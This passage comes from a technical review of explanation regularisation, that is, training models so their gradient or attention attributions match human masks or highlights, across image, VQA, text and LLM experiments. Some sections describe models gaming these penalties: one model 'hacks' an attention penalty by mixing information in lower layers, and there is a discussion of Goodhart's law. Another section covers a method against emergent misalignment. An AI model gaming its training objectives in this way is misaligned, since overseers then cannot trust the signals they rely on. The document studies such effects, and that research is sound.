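Hiding regions at random needs no annotations and accounts for about a third of the total gain. Alignment was the best single objective here, but not on the clothing images. One possible reason is that these models take as input a short list of objects from a separate detector, so the gradient has to be right for a few dozen regions instead of thousands of pixels. Neither paper tests this explanation, and the experiments also used different shortcuts.

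The most accurate model had less plausible attributions than the model with no extra objective. Ying and colleagues argue that plausibility matters only when the explanation is also faithful. Across 4 million predictions, they judged faithfulness by whether the prediction stayed the same when the model was given only the highest-ranked regions and changed when those regions were removed. Among the most faithful explanations, predictions were right about 90% of the time when the explanation fully agreed with the annotations, and about 12.5% of the time when it agreed least. Among unfaithful explanations, agreement made almost no difference to accuracy.

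Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this relationship may not be causal, since a model might both answer correctly and produce a good explanation because the relevant object is easy to see in the image. They also tried to predict which models would do well under the shift. Accuracy on unshifted data had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy under the shift, and adding three measures of whether the model used the right regions did not improve the prediction.

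### Why Decoy MNIST was easier

On Decoy MNIST, the gradient penalty raised test accuracy from 55% to 96%, a far larger improvement than any in the newer experiments. The mask there covers exactly the grey square, so the whole penalty applies to the shortcut. In the clothing images, the mask covers everything outside the object, and a patch is only a small part of that area.

The clothing can also appear anywhere, so a network has to respond to clothing shapes at every position. This gives it gradients on the background even if it ignores the shortcut, like the leakage that Shah and colleagues found in images with a digit in either half. Much of the penalty then acts on harmless sensitivity. Handwritten digits on a black background are also easier to learn than clothing on a photograph, so a network that gives up the shortcut can readily learn the digits instead. Dembinsky and colleagues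 did not vary these properties separately, so it is unclear which matters most.

The penalty may also have been too weak. Ross and colleagues recommended keeping it roughly within a factor of ten of the ordinary loss. In the clothing experiments, the Invariance loss ranged from about the size of the ordinary loss to 100 times smaller, and its weight was never above 1. But even small weights shifted the explanations, and larger ones added little, so a weak penalty can't fully explain why shifting the explanations improved accuracy so little.

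### Masks that cover real evidence

A shortcut often occupies the same pixels as real evidence. A tint colours the clothing as well as the background, and the direction of an X-ray changes how the lungs look. Viviano and colleagues point out that their methods cannot remove a shortcut inside the region marked as relevant. Extending the mask over that region would suppress the evidence too.

Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, examined this problem for linear models, whose weights are their input gradients. The models' features are concepts, such as whether a bird has a certain kind of beak. Experts know that some of these concepts cause the outcome, but the rest are a mixture of unrecognised causes and shortcuts, which standard penalties treat alike.

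To see what can go wrong, suppose the target equals the core feature x1, and the shortcut x2 has a correlation of 0.9 with x1 in training. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1. The loss is the expected squared error plus the squares of the masked weights.

| Masked features | w1 | w2 | Error when x2 is noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Core feature and shortcut | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
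| Core feature only | 0.16 | 0.76 | 1.28 |

Without a penalty, the model ignores the shortcut. Adding a penalty with a mask over both features makes the model use it, because two medium weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight. This example contradicts Hong and colleagues' claim that penalising squared weights always reduces the weight on a shortcut. One of their own experiments also contradicts the claim, because the penalty made a model depend more on a shortcut that was correlated with unrecognised causes.

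The one method that worked on all the artificial datasets penalises each feature in inverse proportion to its estimated causal effect. This effect was set to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, which amounts to telling the method which feature to mask. On pairs of sentences where negation words were the shortcut, penalties strong enough to reduce reliance on those words also made predictions worse.

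The other methods worked in a linear model when the shortcut was correlated only with known causes, but failed in a small neural network on the same data. Hong and colleagues penalised only the network's first-layer weights. The weights in later layers can grow to compensate, leaving the input gradient unchanged, so this failure is not direct evidence that gradient penalties would fail.

Masks can also be wrong because of how researchers make them. According to *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024), many training and test questions concern objects that the detector missed or misidentified, so no region of the input contains the evidence. Annotations based on position also mark neighbouring objects as relevant, which in one dataset raised the average number of supposedly relevant objects per question from 2.6 to 5.4. The paper argues that such errors have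 hidden part of the benefit of these methods, which is a reason for caution about the negative results on VQA-CPv2.

### When agreement becomes the target

Dembinsky and colleagues relate their results to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people optimise it. Their Invariance objective is an unusually direct case because it penalises the share of the gradient outside the object, and their main measure of plausibility is the share inside. For plain gradients, the training loss is therefore essentially one minus the evaluation score. An increase in that score shows that the optimisation worked, but not what the network now uses.

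These experiments also compute their gradient maps from a single logit. If the training objectives do the same, a network can lower the penalty by adding the same function of the input to every logit, which changes no prediction. LIME, SHAP and occlusion also explain a single logit here, so they would not reliably expose this. Tests of accuracy and reliance depend only on which class the network predicts, so they would show that its predictions had not changed.

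### Gradients on words

For text, the gradient with respect to a token's embedding has many entries. A common way to turn them into one score is to multiply each entry by the matching entry of the embedding and add up the products.

The sum can hide a strong dependence. If the embedding is (1, 1) and the gradient is (3, −3), the score is 0, but replacing the token with one whose embedding is (2, 0) would change the output by about 6, going by the gradient. Penalising the length of the gradient avoids this cancellation. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalties on embedding gradients worked well against two names planted in film reviews, but the researchers knew exactly which words were the shortcut.

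The annotations are usually words that people have highlighted as the reason for a label. *ER-Test* (2022) describes tests for models trained on such highlights, using unseen datasets, small edits that change the right answer, and checks of particular skills. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) asked whether the training makes models rely more on the highlighted words. They trained a language model to classify the sentiment of sentences from film reviews and tested it on full reviews from other sources.

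They constrained three kinds of explanation: gradient-times-input, top-layer attention weights, and attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers. In joint training, they added a penalty and chose its weight by classification performance. In constrained training, they forced the penalty close to its lowest reachable value. They also checked the result with DecompX, a separate method that follows each token's contribution through the whole model. They measured agreement with the highlights as an AUC, where random scores would get 50.

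| Constrained explanation | Training | Its own agreement, before and after | DecompX agreement, before and after | F1 on the Movies reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | – | – | 91.0 |
| Gradient-times-input | Joint | 50.7 → 53.8 | 57.5 → 57.6 | 91.1 |
| Gradient-times-input | Constrained | 50.7 → 81.5 | 57.5 → 64.8 | 75.8 |
| Top-layer attention | Joint | 35.6 → 78.6 | 57.5 → 57.8 | 93.1 |
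| Top-layer attention | Constrained | 35.6 → 87.6 | 57.5 → 56.8 | 90.6 |
| Attention rollout | Constrained | 27.9 → 89.1 | 57.5 → 81.3 | 89.6 |

With joint training, the gradient penalty was too weak to change even the gradients much. The attention penalty changed attention a lot but barely changed the DecompX attributions. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model "hacked" the attention penalty by mixing information between words in its lower layers, where the penalty does not apply.

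When training enforced the gradient constraint, the model relied more on the highlighted words, judging by DecompX and the other methods, so in this experiment the constraint changed more than the gradients. But the model then did worse on new reviews, and its results varied widely between runs. The prior may be the cause, because it requires high scores for highlighted words and zero for all the others, which is much stricter than a mask over a known shortcut. Words that nobody highlighted, such as "hardly", can still reverse a sentiment.

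More recent results with highlights are also mixed. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained the attention of four small language models towards human highlights on six datasets. BERT improved when the test topics differed from the training topics, but the effect was inconsistent across tasks and models. Highlights that contained more of the information needed for the label were no more likely to help.

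Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, used no human annotations. During training, their method flags the quarter of tokens with the highest gradient-times-input scores as possible shortcuts and penalises those scores. They trained a model on film, product and hotel reviews and tested it on Twitter posts. The gap in F1 between the reviews and the Twitter posts was 0.244, compared with 0.261 when they flagged tokens at random. This difference is small, given that results varied by about 0.02 between runs.

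The method cannot distinguish a shortcut from a word like "excellent", which should have a high score. It also takes gradients at the model's last layer. If the classifier uses only the final state of the first token, as the paper's definition of its pooled representation suggests, the gradient at every other token is zero. The penalty would then limit the model's confidence overall and could not single out any word.

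### Large language models

For models that generate text, a gradient penalty would have to cover many output tokens, and a mask is hard to write for an open-ended question. Some recent work instead uses attributions in training without penalising input gradients. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) fine-tunes Llama models so that the parts of a question that matter to the answer also matter to the model's stated explanation of it. It measures importance by altering the question and trains on pairs of better and worse explanations, so it needs no derivative of the attribution. A model that relied on a shortcut for both the answer and the explanation would still meet this target, because the target only requires the two attributions to be consistent.

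*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) suggests weighting a response's tokens by attribution when training a model on human preferences, so that training concentrates on the tokens behind a failure. It warns that gradient-based scores can be noisy and less faithful, and instead recommends a method that passes relevance back through the layers.

*TAME* (2026) uses attribution to reduce emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on harmful data about one subject makes a model behave badly on others. The method scores the words in the fine-tuning data and removes the highest-scoring 40% from the training signal. This cut a Llama model's rate of misaligned answers from 8.6% to 0.4%, while removing 40% at random left it at 8.0%. A Qwen model's rate fell from 4.5% to 0.1%, compared with 6.4% under random removal. As with Sufficiency in the clothing images, the scores determine what the model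 trains on, and the evaluation measures the model's answers. However, the removed words are ones the model would have learned to write, so the result does not show which parts of a question it relies on.
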